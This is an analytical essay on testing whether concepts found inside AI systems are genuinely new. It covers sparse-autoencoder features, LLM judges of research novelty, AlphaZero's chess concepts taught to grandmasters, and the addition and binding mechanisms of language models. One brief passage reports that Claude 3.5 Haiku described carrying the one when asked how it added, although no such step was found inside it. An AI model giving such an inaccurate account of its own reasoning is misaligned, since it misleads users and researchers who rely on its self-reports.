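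So as many as two of the features in a top five matched no known mark. These could be marks that biologists have overlooked, but they could just as well reflect differences in how people photographed the specimens. Beattie and colleagues call their results a test of the instrument and leave new discoveries for future work.

### Why most unmatched features will be old

All three tests start from a known concept and measure whether some feature matches it. A high score doesn't show whether a feature with no match is new, which is what a claim of novelty has to establish.

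A pattern may have no match because the inventory is too small. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge matches none of Jing and colleagues' 145 phenomena, but it isn't a new idea. Their choice of fields also matters. The first version of the paper, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, also covered speech sounds, which the later version leaves out, so a feature for rhyme might have a match in the first inventory but not in the second.

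The method may also miss a match that exists. The best SAE in Beattie and colleagues' test left 42% of ordinary object classes without a match. An SAE may also divide familiar content in an unfamiliar way. Makelov and colleagues imagine an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of recipient, repeated name and word order, about 100,000 in all. It could reconstruct every activation well, but no single feature would represent "the recipient is Mary".

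When new concepts are rare, even a very good checker can pass more known features than new ones. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 features are new, and the checker correctly recognises 99% of the known features and passes 90% of the new ones. It would then pass about 100 known features and 9 new ones.

| | Features | Flagged as new |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | 9,990 | about 100 (1%) |
| Truly new | 10 | 9 (90%) |
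| Total | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only about 9 of the 109 flagged features are new, or 8%. In general, if a share p of the features is new, the checker passes a share s of the new ones and recognises a share r of the known ones, then

share of flagged features that are new = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − r))

The weak point is r, because the checker would have to recognise about 99.9% of the known features for half of the flagged ones to be new. Finding more of the new features would hardly help, because even if the checker flagged all 10, it would still wrongly flag about 100 known ones.

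A second checker with the same error rates would cut the 109 to about 9, of which 8 would be new. But this works only if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. If both rely on a search engine that doesn't cover an old conference volume, both will miss the ideas in it.

People can check the shortlist, but it takes time. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of research ideas, or ten minutes a pair. At that speed, checking the 109 features would take a manageable 18 hours. But *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a typical SAE has hundreds of thousands to millions of features. If the same proportions held for a million features, checking the shortlist would take about 1,800 hours.

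### How well people and language models judge novelty

Real judges probably fall well short of the invented checker. The recent measurements concern research ideas and questions, mostly in machine learning, so they are only indirect evidence about patterns inside models.

Experts often disagree about which of two research questions is less obvious. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, asked two experts to make this choice for 50 pairs of questions, each with one from a real paper and one written by GPT-5.5. The experts gave the same answer 60% of the time. But both usually chose the question from the real paper, so they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance. Their kappa was about 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

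To build the benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) started with 6,410 conference submissions and kept only those whose novelty ratings were all within one point of each other. This removed 45% of the submissions. Each reviewer gave two kinds of novelty rating, so some of the spread may reflect differences between one reviewer's two ratings rather than disagreement between reviewers.

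People seem to agree more about the quality of an argument for or against novelty than about novelty itself. In *NovBench* (2026), four evaluators compared pairs of written novelty assessments and reached a kappa of 0.72 on which was better. So it may help to have experts judge a written comparison between the pattern and the closest earlier work, as well as give their impression of the pattern.

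Language models have done badly at grading novelty. Schopf and Färber had seven of them grade 277 ideas from 1 ("not novel") to 5. The best, GPT-5, was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86. None of the models correctly identified any idea whose grade was 1, the grade a rediscovery should get. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found that models' grades cluster around the middle of the scale.

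Language models identify new research questions much better when asked whether someone has already studied them than when asked to grade their novelty. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six current models on 40 research questions that published papers had answered and 40 altered versions that nobody seemed to have studied. The models' novelty grades barely separated the two groups (an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing), while their estimates of the probability that someone had already studied the question reached an AUC of 0.84. A search for new patterns should therefore ask models whether anyone has described the pattern instead of how novel it is.

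Whether a model says a question is new also depends on the format of its answer. Zyskind also tested 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but in ordinary prose it said so plainly for only 8% and mostly described related work as having answered much of the question. The models exaggerated how close particular papers came to answering these questions. They claimed 43 times that a paper answered all or nearly all of one, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

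On a mixed set of questions, Astra's results imply that it recognised about 94% of the studied ones and 99% of the open ones. At those rates, it would flag roughly 610 of the 10,000 features as new, and fewer than 2% of those would actually be new. Claude Fable 5.1 apparently recognised every studied question, but there were only 32, and a model with a true error rate of 9% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right. Showing with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 1% of known ideas would require testing it on about 300 of them with no mistakes.

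Results can also depend on small changes in the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues asked models which of two research ideas was novel. Some prompts mentioned that conference reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel. Removing that remark changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, did no better than older models that saw only five abstracts.

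A cutoff date adds another problem, because a model can't easily exclude what it learned about later years. Zyskind told models to judge ideas from 2022 and 2023 as of their original submission dates. The models labeled 58% of the ideas with the highest human novelty grade as already studied, but only 28% of those with the lowest, probably because the best ideas became well-known papers that the models had learned about. A model judging what was known in 2006 could make the same mistake with twenty years of later research, so it should have to cite a source from before the cutoff, and someone should check that source.

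### Combinations, forgotten papers and other names

Even a careful judge would still find some cases difficult, such as a new combination of old parts. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a model that at first rated an idea joining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. When given papers that presented each concept separately, it rated the idea as merely a combination of existing ingredients, although the papers showed only that the parts were old.

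The search should therefore be for the combination itself. On Schopf and Färber's scale, an idea that combines known approaches in new ways scores a 3. That score seems to fit many patterns that a yes-or-no verdict would have to label either new or known.

Another difficulty is that some ideas were published but almost nobody read them. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but most biologists took no notice until 1900. It therefore helps to record both when someone first described an idea and when it reached textbooks or review articles. Which date matters depends on whether we are asking if anyone had described the idea or if the field widely knew it.

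Automated checkers are least reliable with this kind of idea. Zyskind gave models a list of papers but left out the one that had answered the question. Astra still classified the question as already studied in 92% of cases when it could recall the missing paper, but in only 21% when it couldn't. These figures come from just 26 and 14 questions, respectively. One earlier paper is enough to show that an idea isn't new, but a search may find nothing only because the relevant paper is obscure.

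The same idea can have several names. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be derived from tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. These store a sentence as a sum of vectors, each combining a word with its role, such as "actor" with "subject". Beattie and colleagues also trace SAEs to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Someone who searched only for "sparse autoencoder" could miss both. Two ideas with the same mathematical form aren't necessarily identical, but anyone who claims that one is new should at least know about the other.

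Software that measures how similar two texts are only partly solves the problem. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that the questions from real papers were more similar to the earlier papers behind them than GPT-5.5's questions were. But the experts considered GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too tied to those earlier papers.

Searching with examples may work better. One could show specialists in several fields the sentences that activate a feature, without the automatic label, and ask what they would call the pattern. Suppose the feature marks whoever performs an action, in both "Anna opened the door" and "The door was opened by Anna". One linguist might call this the agentive case, as Charles Fillmore did in 1968, and another might call it a thematic role. A FrameNet editor would probably look for a frame element. All three would be describing an idea from well before 2006.

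## A numerical novelty score: AlphaZero's chess concepts

A literature search depends on finding the right words, but Schut and colleagues tried to measure novelty without using words. They gave each AlphaZero concept a novelty score by comparing it with two sets of chess games, one played by people and one by AlphaZero. Their preprint came out in 2023 and the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), in 2025.

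Chess is a convenient place to test a measure of novelty because people have recorded their games for centuries, and AlphaZero learned to play without seeing any of them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that it still learned many human concepts, so a search for new ones has to exclude these.

### Contrasting the chosen line with a rejected one

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position as input, gives each move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and spends more time on the promising ones. It produces a preferred line of play and many rejected lines.

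Schut and colleagues start with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program choose different moves. The versions are 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Their choices differ because of something AlphaZero learned late, so that knowledge probably isn't elementary.

For each such position, they look for a vector v that is higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, subject to

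v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same depth of the rejected line. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero. (Taken literally, a vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy every inequality, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.)

Suppose the activations along the chosen line are (3, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and those along the rejected line are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). Only the first number is higher in the chosen line in both pairs, so the vector (1, 0, 0) separates the two lines. It might represent something like the activity of White's pieces, which the chosen plan increases.

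A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and the inequality is then reversed. When AlphaZero rates two lines about equally, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers can discard such pairs. They also add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line after one or more moves, which gives them more inequalities and makes accidental solutions less likely.

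Each activation in the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers, but a single position probably supplies far fewer inequalities, so many vectors could separate one good line from its rivals without representing anything that AlphaZero uses elsewhere. Other vectors will represent ideas that every club player knows. The rest of the method tries to remove both kinds of vector.

### Teaching an earlier copy of AlphaZero

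If a vector represents a real concept, it should apply to more than one position. Schut and colleagues search for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes. In effect, each prototype is a chess puzzle whose solution is the move AlphaZero plays.

The teachability filter uses the prototypes to train a weaker player, in four steps.

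1. Choose as the student the latest saved copy from AlphaZero's training that picks the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.
2. Train the student on some of the prototypes to imitate the finished program's move probabilities.
3. Test it on prototypes it hasn't seen, and count how often it now picks the finished program's move.
4. Compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

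The last step is included because imitating a much stronger player should help in almost any position. Students who trained on prototypes improved considerably more on the concept than those who trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training. But they also did better on random positions than the students trained on those. The prototypes apparently taught some general skill along with the concept, which makes the later results with people harder to interpret.

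This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The paper reports this figure when describing the choice of student in step 1, so many concepts may have been removed because no suitable student existed, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

### Counting directions

Before scoring individual concepts, the team looked for evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. They ran 17,184 positions from each kind of game through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to reconstruct the set. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the first two.

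| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23, so the researchers looked for concepts in those two layers. A wider variety of positions probably doesn't explain the difference, since the raw positions from AlphaZero's games (the input row) have a slightly lower rank than those from human games.

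The comparison is still weak evidence of new concepts. A rank counts directions but doesn't show whether the larger set contains the smaller one. The two ranks at layer 19 add up to 16,126, which is less than 16,384, so on these numbers alone the two sets could share no directions. They surely share a great many, but some directions could appear only in the human games. And if superposition is right, a network can fit many more concepts than directions, so the 412 extra directions are a poor guide to the number of extra concepts.

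### How the score works

The novelty score goes a step further and looks at one concept at a time. For each set of games, singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds a series of directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the activations they account for. Let h₁, h₂, … be the directions for human games and a₁, a₂, … those for AlphaZero's. The score of a concept v is then

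score(k) = min over β of ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min over γ of ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

The first term is the error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from the top k human directions, and the second is the error from the top k AlphaZero directions. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept more accurately than the human ones. Both terms use the same k so that neither set gets a lower error just by having more directions. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every k that the researchers try.

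In a toy layer with three numbers, suppose that the top two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for human games, and (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) for AlphaZero's. The scores of two concepts would be:

| Concept | k | Error, human directions | Error, AlphaZero's directions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
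| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The first concept passes, but the second fails because the human directions rebuild it better than AlphaZero's at k = 1, even though AlphaZero's directions rebuild it perfectly at k = 2.

Both versions of the paper seem to name the wrong vectors for computing the score. The matrix of activations is decomposed as Z = UΣVᵀ. Schut and colleagues define Z with one row per position and one column per number in the activation, so at layer 19 it has 17,184 rows and 16,384 columns. They then take the building blocks from the columns of U. Those columns have 17,184 entries each, one per position, while a concept has 16,384, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The columns of V have the right length. They also form a basis for the rows of Z, which is the role Schut and colleagues assign to U. The mistake is presumably only in the notation, and defining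 Z with one column per position would fix it.

The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 passed both.

The test is fairly lenient in some respects. Any score above zero passes. The concepts also come from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage. One could measure this advantage by extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass.

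The order of the directions also matters. If the third human direction in the toy layer were (0, 1, 0), the first concept could be rebuilt perfectly from the human directions at k = 3, and its score would drop to zero. Someone who had stopped at k = 2 would have called the concept new, even though it was present in human games, just less prominently. A positive score over a limited range of k can therefore mean only that a concept is rarer in human play, not that people lack it.

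### Four grandmasters

The researchers next tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world titles.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles unaided. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or explained the concepts in words.

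| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(The paper prints the last result as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but the percentages make the gains look larger than they are. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player solved only one more than before.

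Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, about a seventh of the gain. That looks too small, because if each concept counts once, any set of changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by much less. A simpler test counts only the direction of each change. If each of the 10 concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, 8 or more would have gone up about 5.5% of the time.

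Schut and colleagues are open about the sample and describe the study as a proof of concept.

### What a control group would have shown

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions, a strong player could easily notice that the answer is usually a quiet, odd-looking move and start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this priming may explain part of the gain, though they think players this strong are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious moves. The third-phase puzzles may also have been easier by chance, which is quite possible with only four per concept.

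The study had no control group of grandmasters to rule these explanations out. It did have a suitable control for the artificial students, some of which trained on random positions. Some grandmasters could likewise have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. Such a control is especially important because prototypes improved the artificial students' play even on positions unrelated to the concept.

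Adding a control wouldn't require more world champions. Each player could study only some of the concepts and take the third-phase test on both the studied and unstudied ones, so that researchers could compare the player's results on the two sets. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a similar design for testing written advice. Its 30 puzzles rotate through three conditions (no advice, advice written by a person and advice written by a language model), so each puzzle appears in every condition for some of the players. This prevents an unusually easy batch of puzzles from favouring one kind of advice.

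Another option is to give one group placebo explanations, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two basic chess tactics, forks and pins. One group saw only the recommended moves, and another saw real explanations, such as that a pawn attacks the king and a rook at once. A third group got empty explanations like "This move is the most advantageous".

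*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) had a proper control and 1,155 participants, though its task was much simpler than chess. People chose ten moves through a network of links that won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. In 15 all-human groups, only one of 600 participants discovered this strategy. Another 15 groups included three machine players in the first of five generations, and later generations could learn by watching earlier ones. In 9 of those groups, people used the strategy in every generation, including those without machines. About 30–50% of the participants in the mixed groups could describe it in writing.

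This is much stronger evidence that people learned something from a machine that they would hardly ever have found by themselves. But the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is very old. Farmers apply it when they keep back grain for sowing. An idea can therefore be familiar to everyone and still be very hard to think of in a particular situation, so even a perfect control group in the chess study wouldn't have shown whether the concepts were new.

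### AlphaZero as the judge

Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is more defensible in chess than in most fields, because AlphaZero plays much better than any person. But a position may have two moves of nearly equal strength, and they explain in the preprint that they didn't filter out such positions, so a grandmaster who chose the other good move would be marked wrong. They also report that they counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning was wrong, which guards against lucky guesses but requires someone to judge the reasoning. An independent chess engine could have measured how much each answer weakened the player's position. We would then know whether the players got better at chess or only at predicting AlphaZero.

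The Lichess post raises a different doubt, using one of the paper's examples. The natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's position matters several moves later, when White can sacrifice the queen. The sacrifice gives White the better game if the pawn is on h6 but loses if it isn't.

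Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is a standard idea. The blogger suspects that grandmasters often know the relevant concept and even consider it, but miss a critical move when calculating. If so, AlphaZero's advantage here is its ability to calculate, which Schut and colleagues exclude from their definition of superhuman knowledge.

They would probably reply that the novelty lies in how familiar ideas fit together. One grandmaster called a plan belonging to the same concept useful but "not natural", and the player who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. The researchers also built a graph linking the concept to ones people had already labelled, and found that it was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. That makes it look like a new combination of old parts, as quicksort was. However, the researchers admit that it may not be clear exactly what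 the two example positions have in common. Until someone identifies this, it is hard to rule out that they share only a need for deep calculation.

### Absent from games, or absent from knowledge

Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score to avoid arguments over how to word a concept, and two people with the same data will get the same score.

However, the score only measures whether a concept is harder to rebuild from human games than from AlphaZero's, with both sets of games encoded by AlphaZero's network. Human games record what people played, which isn't the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand a long-term queen sacrifice but avoid it because time is short. Schut and colleagues point out that people also choose moves to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move. Ideas can also appear in books of analysis and composed problems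 without turning up in a sample of tournament games.

The score can also make the opposite error. If strong players had used a pattern for decades without noticing it, their games would contain it, and the score would reject it even though no chess book had described it.

Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, which suggests that the concepts weren't entirely new to them. They may have found some of those moves for unrelated reasons, but it is at least as likely that they already partly understood the concepts.

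The researchers published the puzzles, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so others can't easily check the result. The closest open alternative is Leela Chess Zero, a reimplementation of AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used it to extend the idea of contrasting good and bad lines, replacing single vectors with a sparse autoencoder, and released the code. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. Another network, which plays standard chess at around 2,750 Elo, falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Testing whether AlphaZero's concepts also work in Chess960 would be informative, since a concept that works only from the usual starting position may be closer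 to a memorised pattern.

### Why language models are harder

The novelty score is difficult to apply to language models, but other parts of the method carry over fairly easily. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* notes that researchers had already found directions in language models by contrasting pairs of inputs, including one related to truth. One could also teach concepts to earlier checkpoints of a language model.

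For chess, the two sets of games have independent origins. A language model learns from human writing, so there is no comparable body of machine text that developed independently. Most of the text the model generates would imitate the human text we compared it with.

The remaining differences may also be the wrong ones. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, ran human-written and machine-written Wikipedia text through Llama-8B and compared the activations. Effective rank, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, was higher for the human text, the reverse of AlphaZero's result. By the reasoning Schut and colleagues applied to chess, people would have concepts that the machines lack, and there would be little point in looking for concepts that only the machines have.

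Quaremba and colleagues also found a single direction that separated human text from machine text quite well, using only 10 to 100 examples. They call the property it measures "machineness", and texts that an AI system had edited more heavily scored higher on it. A direction like this could easily get a high novelty score because it is much more prominent in machine text than in human text. But it would mostly reflect how machines write, rather than a new idea about language.

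Researchers could reduce this problem by having the model rewrite human solutions in its own style, then comparing them with machine solutions to the same problems. Mathematics would suit this best, because a computer can check which proofs work, much as a game of chess has a winner. A direction that still favoured the machine's proofs would be less likely to come from style. It would still need the same checks as any other candidate, including a search of the mathematical literature.

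To match Yudkowsky's question, we could take the human directions from texts written before 2006, but this cutoff would cause another problem. The concept of a smartphone app store would probably score as new because hardly anyone had written about one by then, even though it is of no interest to cognitive science.

No published work seems to apply the score to the inside of a language model. The nearest attempt, *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), scores the text that models write. It measures how far a generated text is in meaning from the closest text in the model's training data, and compares this with the same distance for texts written by people. In the SmolLM family of small open models, whose training data is public, the smaller models often wrote more novel text than the larger ones. Smaller models are generally less capable, so a high score of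 this kind is little evidence of insight.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest extending the grandmaster study with conversation. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model would work out what a player already understands, introduce a new concept under a name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters couldn't do. They did not test this proposal, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to evaluate. Every conversation would go differently, so researchers would struggle to tell whether a player had learned because of the concept, the teaching or their own questions.

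A more controlled approach is to decide in advance what to leave out of the model's training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2 could discover the concept of zero through simple arithmetic. The models couldn't, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary text. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and earlier training on language roughly halved the number they needed. People discovered zero well over a thousand years ago, so the models would only have rediscovered it. But because the researchers controlled the examples, a success would have shown that the model had gone beyond them, which a comparison with human games or texts can't establish.

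## Arithmetic, binding, in-context learning and syntax: are the mechanisms new?

No published score measures how new a language model's mechanisms are, so we have to compare them with earlier ideas by hand. This is easier for a mechanism than for a single feature, because we can look for an earlier account of each step in the mechanism and of how the steps fit together. Researchers have worked out a few mechanisms in enough detail to try this, including one for adding two numbers.

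### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The model's answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but the researchers found no such step inside it.

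The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in places that don't look like sums. For example, a journal that began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year reaches volume 36 in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation like this. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong causal evidence, because we can calculate exactly which wrong answer the replacement should produce.

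Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a geometrical account that may describe the same division of labour. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, mainly GPT-J, the one in which Meng and colleagues moved the Eiffel Tower. They propose that the activation for a number a is roughly

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

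The matrix C, which they fitted to the model, turns the nine entries in brackets into an activation. The first entry grows with a. Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle that takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers to go round. With only one circle, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase.

To add b to a, the model turns each of a's hands by the angle of b's. This is the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 in a tiny network trained on remainders. For 36 + 59 it gives:

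| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The dial for 100 has a separate position for each number from 0 to 99, but these positions are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for 10, they are 36° apart. The slow dial is therefore best for the rough size and the fast ones for the last digit. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every dial, but the steadily growing entry helps distinguish them. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work that also found slow waves for the size of an answer and fast ones for remainders.

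To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activation instead raised it by 8.34, and using a nine-number summary from principal component analysis raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. But for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, the helix did worse than the summary, so the activations probably also contain other information about numbers.

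The same dials appear in tasks where we wouldn't expect them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama works out which month is six months after August using ordinary base-10 addition, rather than a dial with twelve positions. It also reports that probes trained on addition can steer the model's answers to such questions.

It is less clear that this is a general method of addition. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models rely on a collection of separate rules of thumb, each stored in particular neurons. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each number being added from the model's activations, but could barely read the last digit of the sum. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits, whereas a child who has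 learned to carry can add numbers of any length, given enough paper.

### What was known about addition before 2006

Almost every part of this has a precedent. The IBM 1620, a computer from 1959, had no circuits for addition and looked up the sums of single digits in a table, much as the 6 + 9 feature does. Ancient Chinese mathematicians identified numbers by their remainders, and engineers were designing computers around the idea in the 1950s. As for the two paths, in 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man who could no longer do exact sums after brain damage but could still reject answers that were far too large. They concluded that people have separate systems for exact and approximate calculation.

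The helix has precedents too. In 1982 the psychologist Roger Shepard represented musical pitch as a helix that rises with frequency and completes one turn per octave. The closest match for the Clock algorithm is probably Thomas Draper's 2000 method for adding numbers on a quantum computer, which also rotates through a set of angles with different periods. Draper's periods are powers of two, and his method came from outside both AI and cognitive science.

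The best argument for novelty is that nobody in those two fields seems to have proposed that a mind or a program adds decimal numbers by turning several dials at once and combining the result with a rough estimate. Most earlier accounts of mental arithmetic involve memorised facts, counting or carrying. But the mechanism's two components, remainders and an estimate of size, were already familiar, which is the best argument against novelty. Some of its details may also be accidents of engineering. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the way the text was split into tokens determined whether the waves appeared.

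The arrangement is probably new to AI and cognitive science, as quicksort was in 1961, but its parts are old. Cases like this therefore get different answers depending on whether we follow the title of Yudkowsky's question or his paragraph on intent.

### Remembering who lives where

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome" has to keep track of which city belongs to which person. Psychologists call this binding. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that large enough models in the Pythia and LLaMA families do it with matching tags, which they called binding IDs. The activation at each name or city is roughly a sum of two vectors, one for its content and one for its tag:

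Alice + p₁, Paris + c₁, Bob + p₂, Rome + c₂

When a question mentions Alice, the model finds the city whose tag goes with p₁. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference p₂ − p₁ from many examples. Adding this difference to the first person's activation and subtracting it from the second person's should swap their tags. When they did this, the model gave each person the other's city.

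The symbolic formula lives(Alice, Paris) records the same fact but doesn't explain how a network could store it as numbers. Smolensky showed how in 1990, using tensor products. To bind a person with vector (1, 2) to a role with vector (0, 1), he multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second, which gives (0, 1, 0, 2). He then adds the vectors for all the bindings in a sentence to get a single vector.

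Binding IDs are simpler because they only need addition. Addition wouldn't work for Smolensky, because the four tagged vectors above would add up to the same total whichever city had which tag, so the pairing would be lost. A language model can use addition because it keeps a separate activation for every token.

An even closer precedent is a network that Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde described in 1993. Its units fire rhythmically, and their timing serves as the tag. Units that belong together fire at the same moment in the cycle, so "Alice" might fire with one role and "Bob" with another. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the tags vary continuously and that the model more easily confuses tags that are close together. The 1993 network would likewise more easily confuse groups of units that fired at nearly the same moment.

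Binding IDs look like a rediscovery, because the idea that a shared tag links the parts of a fact was familiar well before 2006. Nobody in 1993 had proposed adding fixed tags to word vectors and then matching them by attention, but this difference is mostly in how the tag is stored.

### An optimisation method inside a small transformer

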